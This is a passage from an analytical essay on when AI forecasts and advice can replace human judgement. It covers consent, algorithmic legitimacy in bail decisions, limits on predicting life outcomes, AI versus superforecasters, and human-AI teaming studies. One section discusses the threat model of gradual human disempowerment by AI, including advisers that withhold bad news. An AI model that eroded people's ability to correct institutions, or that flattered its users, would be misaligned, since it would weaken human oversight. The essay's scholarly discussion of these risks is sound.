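If a patient is awake, her doctors should ask her before they operate, even if an AI system has already predicted her answer. They need her consent, and a forecast that she would consent doesn't give them permission, just as a reliable forecast of someone's vote doesn't count as a vote. Few people would accept an operation or a marriage based only on a forecast of their consent, though those who care only about results may see no difference if the forecast is right.

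There may also be no right answer to forecast. Suppose she is deciding whether to give up her job to look after her father. She might reach either decision after equally careful thought and be able to defend it. Her values on this question take shape partly as she decides. A system could forecast a 55% chance that she will quit, but that doesn't make quitting the better choice. And if she hears the forecast, it may lead her to quit and so appear to have been accurate.

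For groups, even perfect knowledge of everyone's values can leave the question open. Suppose that a town has one empty site and its residents fall into three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Park | Housing | School |
| Group B | Housing | School | Park |
| Group C | School | Park | Housing |

In a town choosing whether to build a park, housing or a school, two-thirds of residents might prefer the park to housing, two-thirds housing to the school, and two-thirds the school to the park. Whichever the town built, a majority would have preferred something else. An AI system given every resident's ranking would still need a rule for combining the rankings, and different rules can produce different winners. The system could predict which rule the residents would favour, but they might disagree about that too.

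So the boundary between prediction and judgement is less secure than it looked in 2019. A good enough system could take over much of the work of finding out what people want. But it could not consent for them, and it could not settle conflicts among them without a rule that somebody had chosen.

### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

If a tax office investigates someone because a computer picked her out, she will want to know why. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that the answer affects whether the office has the right to act at all. "Algocracy" is his term for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit what people can do within it. His argument concerns public bodies that can force people to comply, and it has two premises:

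1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do either.

It follows that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

The first premise is that good results are not enough to make a decision legitimate. Danaher points out that someone who cared only about results might have to approve of cruelty to a witness if it made the verdict more accurate. He also rejects the view that a respectful procedure can excuse terrible results, and thinks legitimacy depends on both the procedure and the results.

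Danaher thinks that telling the taxpayer only that the system finds likely tax evaders doesn't meet the demand for understanding. She doesn't need to follow every line of code, but she must be able to examine and challenge the factors that counted against her. Danaher sees three obstacles to this. Companies and governments keep their programs secret, machine-learning systems find rules that nobody wrote and few can interpret, and each program runs on top of many others. He doesn't want to ban such systems, since they may produce better results and could be less biased than officials. He considers human review and several other ways of keeping people involved, but doubts that any one of them would be enough.

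The usual reply is that human decisions are often opaque too. Danaher himself says that experts may know more than they can explain, and he makes the same objection to government by experts. The weaker bail judges could hardly have given defendants a good explanation, because they were reacting partly to a crime somebody else had committed that week. The algorithm they overruled was far easier to follow. It added up points for facts such as age and previous convictions, and the judges could check the sum by hand. A defendant could dispute a conviction wrongly attributed to him much more easily than he could dispute the influence of a judge's mood.

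This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that people are transparent and machines are not. It works less well for LLMs, which can give fluent reasons that may have little to do with how they reached their answers. People also invent reasons after the fact, so the important question is whose reasons we can check better, and those could turn out to be the machine's.

The reply also leaves out answerability, which is a separate demand. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only by leading to breaches of what rulers owe the public. An official who hides her reasons is failing in a duty that voters or a court can enforce, whereas a program has no such duties and nobody can punish it.

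American courts have tried to keep someone answerable for decisions by leaving a judge in charge. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing on condition that judges kept their discretion over how to use them. But a judge with the final word may still use the score to avoid blame. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. This fits the idea that judges had less to fear from a mistake if they could point to the algorithm.

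Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their old habits soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges seem to have been protecting themselves from blame rather than making better decisions.

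Requiring a person to sign each decision is therefore weak protection. Someone has to answer for the system as a whole, including what it aims at, how often it fails and who is harmed by its mistakes. That could be a minister or an agency with the power to change or withdraw the system, while people it has wronged keep a right of appeal. The system could then make most individual decisions, and citizens would still be able to dismiss someone responsible for it.

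### Losing the power to change course

Citizens can dismiss a minister only while their votes affect who governs. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling or suddenly becoming much more powerful. Each step could look like a sensible decision to give a machine a job it does better than people.

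The argument is that institutions serve people partly because people have explicit controls over them, such as votes and the choice of what to buy. People also have a less visible control, because institutions need them to do the work. A government that mistreats its citizens loses workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces human labour and thought, institutions lose this reason to look after people, and the explicit controls weaken too.

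Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and a fifth of the country's workers go on strike. It loses 16% of its revenue and has to listen. If AI companies instead provided 90% of the revenue and taxes on wages 10%, the government would lose only 2% of its revenue in the same strike.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to spread from one part of society to another. Companies that grow rich from AI can buy political influence and shape what people read and watch, and politics and culture in turn affect who gets rich. Eventually, people might be unable to reverse the process even if most of them wanted to. By then they might also have lost the skill to tell whether the machines were deciding well. Regular correction protects people from a badly chosen objective, but it would end once they could no longer insist on changes.

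The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised the main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* when Kulveit and colleagues presented it online. He argued that if AI systems reliably do what their users want, people can ask them where things are heading. A shareholder whose AI adviser told her that a new company structure would leave her powerless would vote against it out of self-interest. She would not need to coordinate with anyone or care about humanity. Greenblatt does worry that a few people could use AI to seize power, which is a different danger from everyone losing it.

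A co-author conceded that the paper had not dealt with this objection directly, and replied that a warning may not help people who are competing. If every company would prefer to keep its human managers but the first to replace them would capture the market, each may replace them even though it foresees an outcome none of them wants. How likely this is depends on how hard it is to agree on a limit. A second reply was that companies and governments develop and deploy most AI, so it may serve those organisations rather than the individuals in them. A government-controlled system might refuse to tell a citizen how to resist the government. Another participant added that advisers that follow their users' wishes won't warn users who would rather not hear bad news.

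The objection gives a reason to think humanity as a whole is less likely to lose control, at least if alignment works. It is much less reassuring for people who own no shares. Greenblatt accepts that power among people might become extremely unequal, and someone with no wealth or bargaining power has little means of changing course, whether a machine or a billionaire is in charge.

Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would watch their own decline without fighting it. History suggests that they would organise, split into camps and push governments to change direction, perhaps long before AI was capable of what they feared. This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which decline leads smoothly to disaster. But strikes and boycotts work because somebody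 needs the strikers' labour or the boycotters' money. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI would reduce both needs, resistance would have to come early to succeed.

This is an argument about incentives, not an empirical finding. Nobody has observed a society in which machines do most of the work. The nearest comparison is with states that rely on oil or mineral revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes, but those states still need people to run them.

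### What better AI would change

Private knowledge becomes a weaker reason to keep human judgement as AI improves. Each new source that a system can read leaves fewer exceptions that only a person could spot, and most people already handle exceptions badly. The argument still holds for knowledge that never reaches the system.

Better AI also weakens the argument that only people can work out what people value. If researchers find ways to check machines' explanations, it weakens the objection that machines can't explain themselves too. But decisions still need consent, a choice between conflicting interests and someone who is accountable for the result, and a more accurate forecast doesn't provide any of these.

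The argument about losing control grows stronger as AI becomes more capable, because institutions need people less as machines do more of the work. Good alignment would reduce the danger but not remove it, since an aligned system can faithfully serve an organisation that no longer needs most people.

The case for human judgement is therefore weakest when a judge overrules risk scores one defendant at a time, and much stronger when voters and legislators decide what bail is for, how many wrongly jailed people are too many, and whether to keep using the algorithm.

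## How predictable the results of decisions are

Even after legislators decide what bail is for, they have to predict what their law will do. How much a better forecaster could help them depends on why forecasts go wrong. A forecaster may use the available information badly or lack important information, or the result may depend on chance. Advanced AI could use information better and perhaps gather more of it, but no system can predict the part of a result that depends on chance.

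### Three sources of error

Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose that 100 people with identical application forms rent flats, and that 30 of them will fall behind on the rent within a year. A letting agent who has no idea what to expect gives each tenant a 50% chance of falling behind. He is off by 0.5 every time, so his Brier score is 0.25. His colleague has studied old records and gives each tenant a 30% chance. Her score is

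0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21

Nobody can do better with the forms alone, because identical forms have to lead to identical forecasts. Suppose, though, that half the tenants work for a company in trouble, and the form does not ask where they work. Half of these tenants will fall behind, compared with 10% of the others. Someone who knew where everyone worked would forecast 50% for the first group and 10% for the second, and score 0.17. If no other information available in advance would improve the forecasts, the remaining 0.17 is due to chance.

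Of the agent's score of 0.25, 0.04 comes from poor use of the forms, 0.04 from a missing fact and 0.17 from chance. A perfect AI system that saw only the forms could cut the score to 0.21 at best. Some of what counts as chance today may later count as missing information, since an illness that looks like bad luck now may become predictable once there is a blood test for it.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

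*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest used data from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, and came from home visits, psychological tests, and interviews with parents, teachers and children between the child's birth and age nine.

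The 160 teams saw six outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half. The outcomes, all from when the child was 15, were the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

On the contest's scale, 0 means no better than guessing the average for every family, and 1 means perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.2 means explaining only about 20% of the variance, close to the 16% that had disappointed Dawes's dean.

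A simple model that used only four facts did almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. The facts were the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and her marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or a similar measure, when the child was nine. The entries' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so combining them helped little.

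In the contest, hundreds of researchers with a rich data set and the best methods of the time could barely improve on predictions based on four facts. The contest ran in 2017, before today's LLMs existed, so its scores don't show the limit of what current AI could do.

### What the records missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*). They deliberately included many children whose grades the best model had got badly wrong.

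Bella had a happy childhood with married parents who both had steady jobs. Then her father died, and by 15 she was getting into fights and struggling in class. The model expected Charles's grades to average 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. He was attending an online school from the basement that term, and often played video games instead of working. His grades recovered after his mother found out and moved him back upstairs. Nobody making a prediction when these children were nine could have known that Bella's father would die or that Charles would spend a term working in the basement.

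In other cases, the records left out something that already mattered. Lola averaged 3.75, while the model predicted 3.04. Her mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school. Hennessey averaged 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71. At nine, she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant answer available, but the records did not show that they fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police.

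The interviews did not identify a short list of extra questions that would have corrected most of the predictions. If researchers asked many more questions, a model would need data on more families to learn which answers matter. With 1,000 facts about each child, a model that considers every fact and every pair of facts has 500,500 effects to estimate, and the contest provided data on 2,121 families to learn from.

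An LLM might avoid part of this problem because its training text already contains a lot about how people's lives go. A more recent contest in the Netherlands included an LLM.

### Predicting births

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how well 147 researchers in a contest predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The researchers could use survey data, with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and some could also use government records on about six million. One team turned records into life histories in ordinary text and trained an LLM on them. The LLM scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of an older method that combines many decision trees. The contest took place in 2024, so it did not test current LLMs.

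The score, called F1, has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of new parents whom a model identified with the share of its positive predictions that were correct. The best survey model identified 66% of the new parents, and 91% of those it predicted would have a child had one, for a score of 0.76. But a model that used only whether and when people intended to have children scored 0.64, and just 38% of the survey entries scored higher.

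The government records covered thousands of times as many people, but when Sivak and colleagues compared the best model of each kind on the same people, the one based on records had larger errors. People's answers about their plans were more useful for prediction than their tax and housing histories. Records on more people would not have helped much, because the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people.

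Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which everyone's intentions were known and fixed, and the only uncertainty came from the time it takes to conceive, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. Even then, a model could score only between 0.86 and 0.94 on a group like the one in the survey, depending mostly on how many births resulted from failed contraception.

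The best real score was 0.76, so there is probably room for improvement, but nobody knows how much. Some of what the simulation treats as chance might be predictable with better medical data. But the simulation leaves out chance events in people's jobs and relationships, which also affect whether they have children.

### AI against expert forecasters

LLMs have done much better on questions about public events, such as whether a law will pass or what oil will cost. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main test that compares them with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict records. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and are more often about one-off events.

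In spring 2026, superforecasters still had a clear lead over the best AI system on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. By July, systems from several companies were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

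The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The superforecasters' overall score gives the set of 57 market questions the same weight as the set of 521 data questions, according to *The copier line*, an online analysis of the leaderboard. Some superforecasters object, in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that with so many AI systems entering, one would eventually beat their score by luck. The institute plans to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

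Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of old predictions by having its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the team of top bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
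|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. But individual professionals took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the tie applies only to the best bots.

These bots search for news, make several forecasts and combine them. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, estimates that a good set-up of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that models with a standard prompt would pass its professionals by mid-2027, so it is not very surprising that the best bots matched them in 2026.

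In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants had forecast, for example, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and the price of Brent crude. AI systems also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches.

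Earlier papers claimed that AI matched the best human forecasters, but most of them tested it on questions whose answers were already known. A model may have seen the answer in its training data or may find it in a search, and telling it to ignore what it knows does not work well. In one of these papers, an LLM scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions and a human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. The LLM won only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the crowd's, and the result did not hold on other questions. ForecastBench and Metaculus use questions that nobody can answer yet, so their results are much more convincing.

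### How much room is left above people?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple tools. They argue that chance plays a large part in such events and that trained people already forecast them nearly as well as is possible.

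The 2026 results are compatible with this, because AI matched trained people but did not outperform them. But AI has only just reached that level and may go on to exceed it. If the limit is close, AI's progress should slow down around the level of the best forecasters. The bots' score against Metaculus's professionals hardly changed between spring and summer 2026, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but one season is too short to tell whether progress is slowing.

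Other evidence suggests that forecasts could still improve. A 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead, so much of what looked like chance to the regular forecasters was predictable. This is a reason to be wary of assuming that the best performance so far is the limit, though it doesn't prove that superforecasters could be beaten by a similar margin. On ForecastBench's data questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in the July preliminary results. AI may have more room to outperform people on those questions, which depend on looking up and analysing large amounts of data, than in geopolitics, which Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about.

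AI forecasts matter in practice even if they are only as accurate as those of superforecasters. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. People could now get forecasts of similar quality for many decisions that never justified hiring an expert.

### Rare and distant events

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare, surprising events such as revolutions, according to the magazine Prospect. Forecasting tournaments can hardly test this. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of a revolution each year. Over many such cases, a forecaster who always says 0% will have an average Brier score of 0.0100, and one who always gives the correct 1% will score 0.0099. The scores barely differ, but a government that believes there is a small risk of revolution will act very differently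 from one that believes there is none.

Unprecedented events are also hard to predict. In 1962, American spy planes stopped flying over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that a system trained only on past data would tend to make the same mistake. But people made this mistake in 1962, so the case doesn't show that they are better than AI at foreseeing such events.

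Both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which may work badly in a field that keeps speeding up. Some experts don't think AI is unusually hard to forecast, because its abilities tend to improve together and several wrong forecasts may count as a single mistake.

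There is little evidence on whether people or AI are better at forecasting events many years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an edge, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

### Forecasting what a decision will change

Nearly all of these tests measure predictions of what will happen. But a person making a decision needs to know how likely each outcome is if she takes a particular action, which is the P_A(*o*) in the expected-utility sum. An ordinary weather forecast is enough for the walker with the umbrella, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain, but most important decisions do affect what the person wants to predict.

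Suppose a school can afford a tutor for only one student. Anna has an 80% chance of failing her exams, or 78% with a tutor. Ben has a 40% chance of failing, or 20% with a tutor. A perfectly accurate forecast of who will fail would lead the school to tutor Anna, but tutoring Ben would do ten times as much good. Lundberg and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to focus less on a prediction's accuracy and more on whether using it improves results.

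The school might ask for a conditional forecast instead, such as how likely pupils are to fail if they have a tutor. That can be accurate and still mislead. Imagine that teachers send tutors mostly to pupils who are struggling:

| | Failed with a tutor | Failed without a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling pupils | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Strong pupils | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All pupils | 41 of 100 (41%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

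If we know only that a pupil has a tutor, the correct forecast is a 41% chance that she fails, about twice the chance for a pupil without one. Yet tutoring helps both kinds of pupil if they are otherwise alike. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives a political example, in which a bad economy makes voters turn to the Democrats and then continues after the election. A forecaster can then correctly expect a worse economy if the Democrats win, even if their policies do no harm.

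A forecaster can correct for this by comparing similar cases, as the separate rows in the table do. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a person to work through but manageable for an AI system. The method still fails if it leaves out a factor that matters, such as whether a relative came to the bail hearing, which the file doesn't record.

When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In late 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was probably still behind superforecasters on conditional questions, but they had no recent measurements.

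Forecasts of an action's effect are also hard to score, because we see only what happened after the choice someone made, not what would have happened after a different one. The institute is trying to address this with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes. Outside a game, the closest equivalent is a randomised trial. For example, researchers might choose at random which pupils get a tutor, then compare them with the pupils who don't.

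## Whether people with AI decide better than either alone

Randomised experiments can also show how AI advice changes people's decisions. Researchers give some participants an AI system, leave others to work alone, and compare the results. They have now run hundreds of these experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

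### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues have pooled these experiments twice. Their first review, which GlobeNewswire's *Humans and AI* (2024) summarises, covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments tested older kinds of AI, such as programs that sort images into categories. The second review, from October 2026, covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The two reviews share almost no studies.

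Both measure differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If people working alone average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.5 means people with AI average about 65.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
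| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The estimate may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished.

The −0.35 estimate comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance, and it was still −0.20 after the researchers removed eight experiments with unusual results. The comparison is slightly biased against the combination. In a small experiment, whichever of the person or the AI did better alone may have done so partly by luck, which could account for some of the gap.

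These averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or bank. In the 2026 review, more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance differences in who took part. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 97.7% for the 2024 review. The 2026 review also combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, so not all of its results are about decisions.

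AI agents did most of the work on the 2026 review, including finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers and had an AI model from a different family check other samples. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which papers to include. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from 30 papers. These results are reassuring, but different models can make the same mistakes, and nobody independent has audited the review.

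### Where people gain most

In the 2026 review, how much AI helped people depended most on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. People gained a lot from AI that was better than they were, but not from AI that was worse. AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, while the two did about equally well on creative tasks.

The kind of task mattered in the earlier review too. People with AI often did worse than the AI alone at spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients. But people and AI together often did better than either alone at creative tasks such as writing or making images. The researchers suggest this is because some parts of creative work suit people and others suit AI. For example, a person can think of an idea for a picture and leave the detailed drawing to the AI.

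The 2026 review similarly found that people and AI did better by both measures when they handled different sub-tasks than when they worked on the same one. This is plausible, because a person who does a separate part of the job does not have to decide whether to believe the AI about her own part. But the review compared different experiments one factor at a time, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Experiments that divided the labour may also have differed in other ways that explain their better results.

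The evidence on explanations is more mixed. In the 2026 review, working with AI improved people's performance more when the AI explained its answers. Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues reanalysed the 74 papers behind the first review and looked at whether participants learned if their decisions had been right, wissen.de's *Max-Planck-Institut* reports. When people got both explanations and this feedback, they and the AI together tended to do better than the better of the two did alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, so people may need to see how often the AI is right before explanations help them.

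Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition also included quick, clear feedback. But only 10 of the 74 studies provided any feedback, and none gave it to only some participants, so the evidence that feedback helps is still weak.

### How a person can make a better system worse

A person who can override a more accurate AI system improves on its decisions only if more than half of her overrides are right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people override AI, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, a video was fake or a defendant would be arrested again.

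People and the AI initially disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. Each question had two possible answers, so one of them had to be right. The AI was right in 21 of these disagreements and the person in 13. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements in which it was right and 20% of those in which it was wrong. The table shows how many of the 34 disagreements would end with the right answer under different rules.

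| Who settles the disagreement | AI was right (21 cases) | AI was wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, ignoring the AI | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The person, after seeing the AI's answer | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A coin toss | 10.5 | 6.5 | 17 |
| The AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Seeing the AI's answer helped people, but they did barely better than chance at choosing between its answer and their own. They overrode the AI in about 24 of the 34 cases and were right to do so in about 10.

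People lost the most by ignoring good advice. They also followed some bad advice, which experiments with deliberately wrong advice measure more directly. Telling people to trust the AI more would lead them to follow more of the good advice but also more of the bad. If they trusted it completely, they would do exactly as well as the AI. To do better, they would have to recognise which of its answers are wrong.

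### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between a person and an AI system can be very informative if their errors are unrelated. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 83%. But if both are reacting to the same mark on the same scan, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treated the two flags as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect, would believe it was 83%.

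The same mistake affects estimates. Suppose that a valuer prices a house from the sales of 20 similar houses, and an AI system does the same. Measured on a convenient scale, each estimate has an error variance of 1. They have 16 of the 20 sales in common, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.8. The average of the two estimates has an error variance of

(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.9

If the valuer thinks the estimates are independent, she leaves out the last term in the brackets and gets 0.5. She then expects averaging to reduce her typical error by 29%, but it reduces it by only 5%. As a result, she may bid too confidently or skip a survey that she needed.

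Correlation neglect can also make the estimate itself worse. Suppose the valuer weights each estimate by the number of sales behind it and already knows 80% of the sales the AI uses. She then counts every shared sale twice. The table shows the error variance, so lower is better.

| Sales the AI uses | Shared with the valuer | Valuer alone | AI alone | Valuer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.06 |
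| 20 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The weakest AI makes her estimate less accurate. It adds one sale she didn't know about, but she gives its estimate a fifth of the weight when it should get only a seventeenth because most of their sales overlap. If the AI uses more than 12 sales, the benefit of the new information outweighs the harm from counting shared sales twice. Only the AI in the second row produces synergy. The strongest AI is more accurate without her, since it already uses every sale she knows about and her input only distorts its estimate.

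Amin and colleagues show that this pattern is general in their model. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would never do worse with the AI's advice than without it. But if a person ignores the correlation between the sources, a weak AI can make her decisions worse when she already knows more than half of its evidence. As AI improves, it eventually does better alone than with a person, unless people also get better at using it.

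In the model, a more powerful AI that draws on the same pool of evidence picks up familiar and new facts in roughly constant proportions, so its overlap with what people know does not shrink. The overlap changes if the AI gets access to a new kind of data, or if people shift their attention to things it has no data on. Developers could also train it to predict what people miss, even if this did not make it more accurate when used alone. The valuer would get more from an AI that had studied five sales she had never heard of than from the one in the first row.

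A valuer who gave the weakest AI very little weight would avoid most of the damage, even if she distrusted it only because she disliked computers. The researchers therefore suggest that programs should sometimes discourage people from relying on them. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* gives their example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. The program could show her how uncertain its answer is and prompt her to look for other evidence.

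### A test on physics, mathematics and moral questions

The same group (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the model that adds trust, meaning how much weight people give the AI's evidence compared with the ideal weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* uses data from an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on physics, mathematics and moral dilemmas. Each worker answered alone, said how confident they were, saw an AI system's response and then gave a final answer. Some worked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and others with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers.

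AI raised the workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%, but people working with either model were not clearly more accurate than that model alone. People with GPT-4o got 85.1% right, while GPT-4o alone would have got 88.4%. People with Llama got 79.5% right and Llama alone 78.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The workers gave the AI's evidence only a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. Kong and colleagues calculated how the workers would have done if they had settled each disagreement by choosing the answer more likely to be right, given their stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, they would have sided with the AI in 92% of disagreements instead of 70%, and their accuracy would have risen to 87.7%, almost as high as that of GPT-4o alone.

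With Llama, the rule would have done 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. It used only the two numbers, while the workers could read Llama's reasoning and apparently noticed some of its mistakes. This is slight evidence that people can improve decisions by examining an AI's answer, at least when the AI is weak enough to make mistakes they can spot. The rule also had an advantage that real users lack, because the researchers had asked the models each question up to 50 times to measure how often they were right.

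The workers already had about 20% of the AI's evidence on mathematics, 4% on physics and almost none on the moral questions. According to Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), overlap was low in physics because the AI knew more equations than the workers, and low on the moral questions because the workers knew more about human norms.

Such low overlap makes this a weak test of the harm from double counting. In the model, people who ignore all overlap can become less accurate with an AI's help only if the overlap is greater than 1 − *β*/2, where *β* is their level of trust. That limit is 50% at full trust (*β* = 1) and about 86% at the workers' level of 0.285, far above any overlap in the experiment. The results show that the workers noticed some of the overlap, but they don't show how much. They are good evidence that people gave too little weight to a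 strong AI on questions like these, but we can learn little from them about a radiologist who reads the same scan as the AI.

Other researchers do report that people neglect correlation when they use AI predictions. One of them told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that it is harder to tell whether people use generative AI well. If a program gives a 70% chance of disease, researchers can calculate how far a doctor should change her mind, but there is no obvious way to do that for three paragraphs of advice from a chatbot.

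### Judges, a risk score, and both together

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that made the same comparison between people alone, AI alone and people with AI, this time on real bail decisions. The judge saw a risk score and its recommendation in randomly chosen cases, so the cases with and without it were alike on average. The researchers counted it as a mistake to demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or to release someone without cash bail who then misbehaved.

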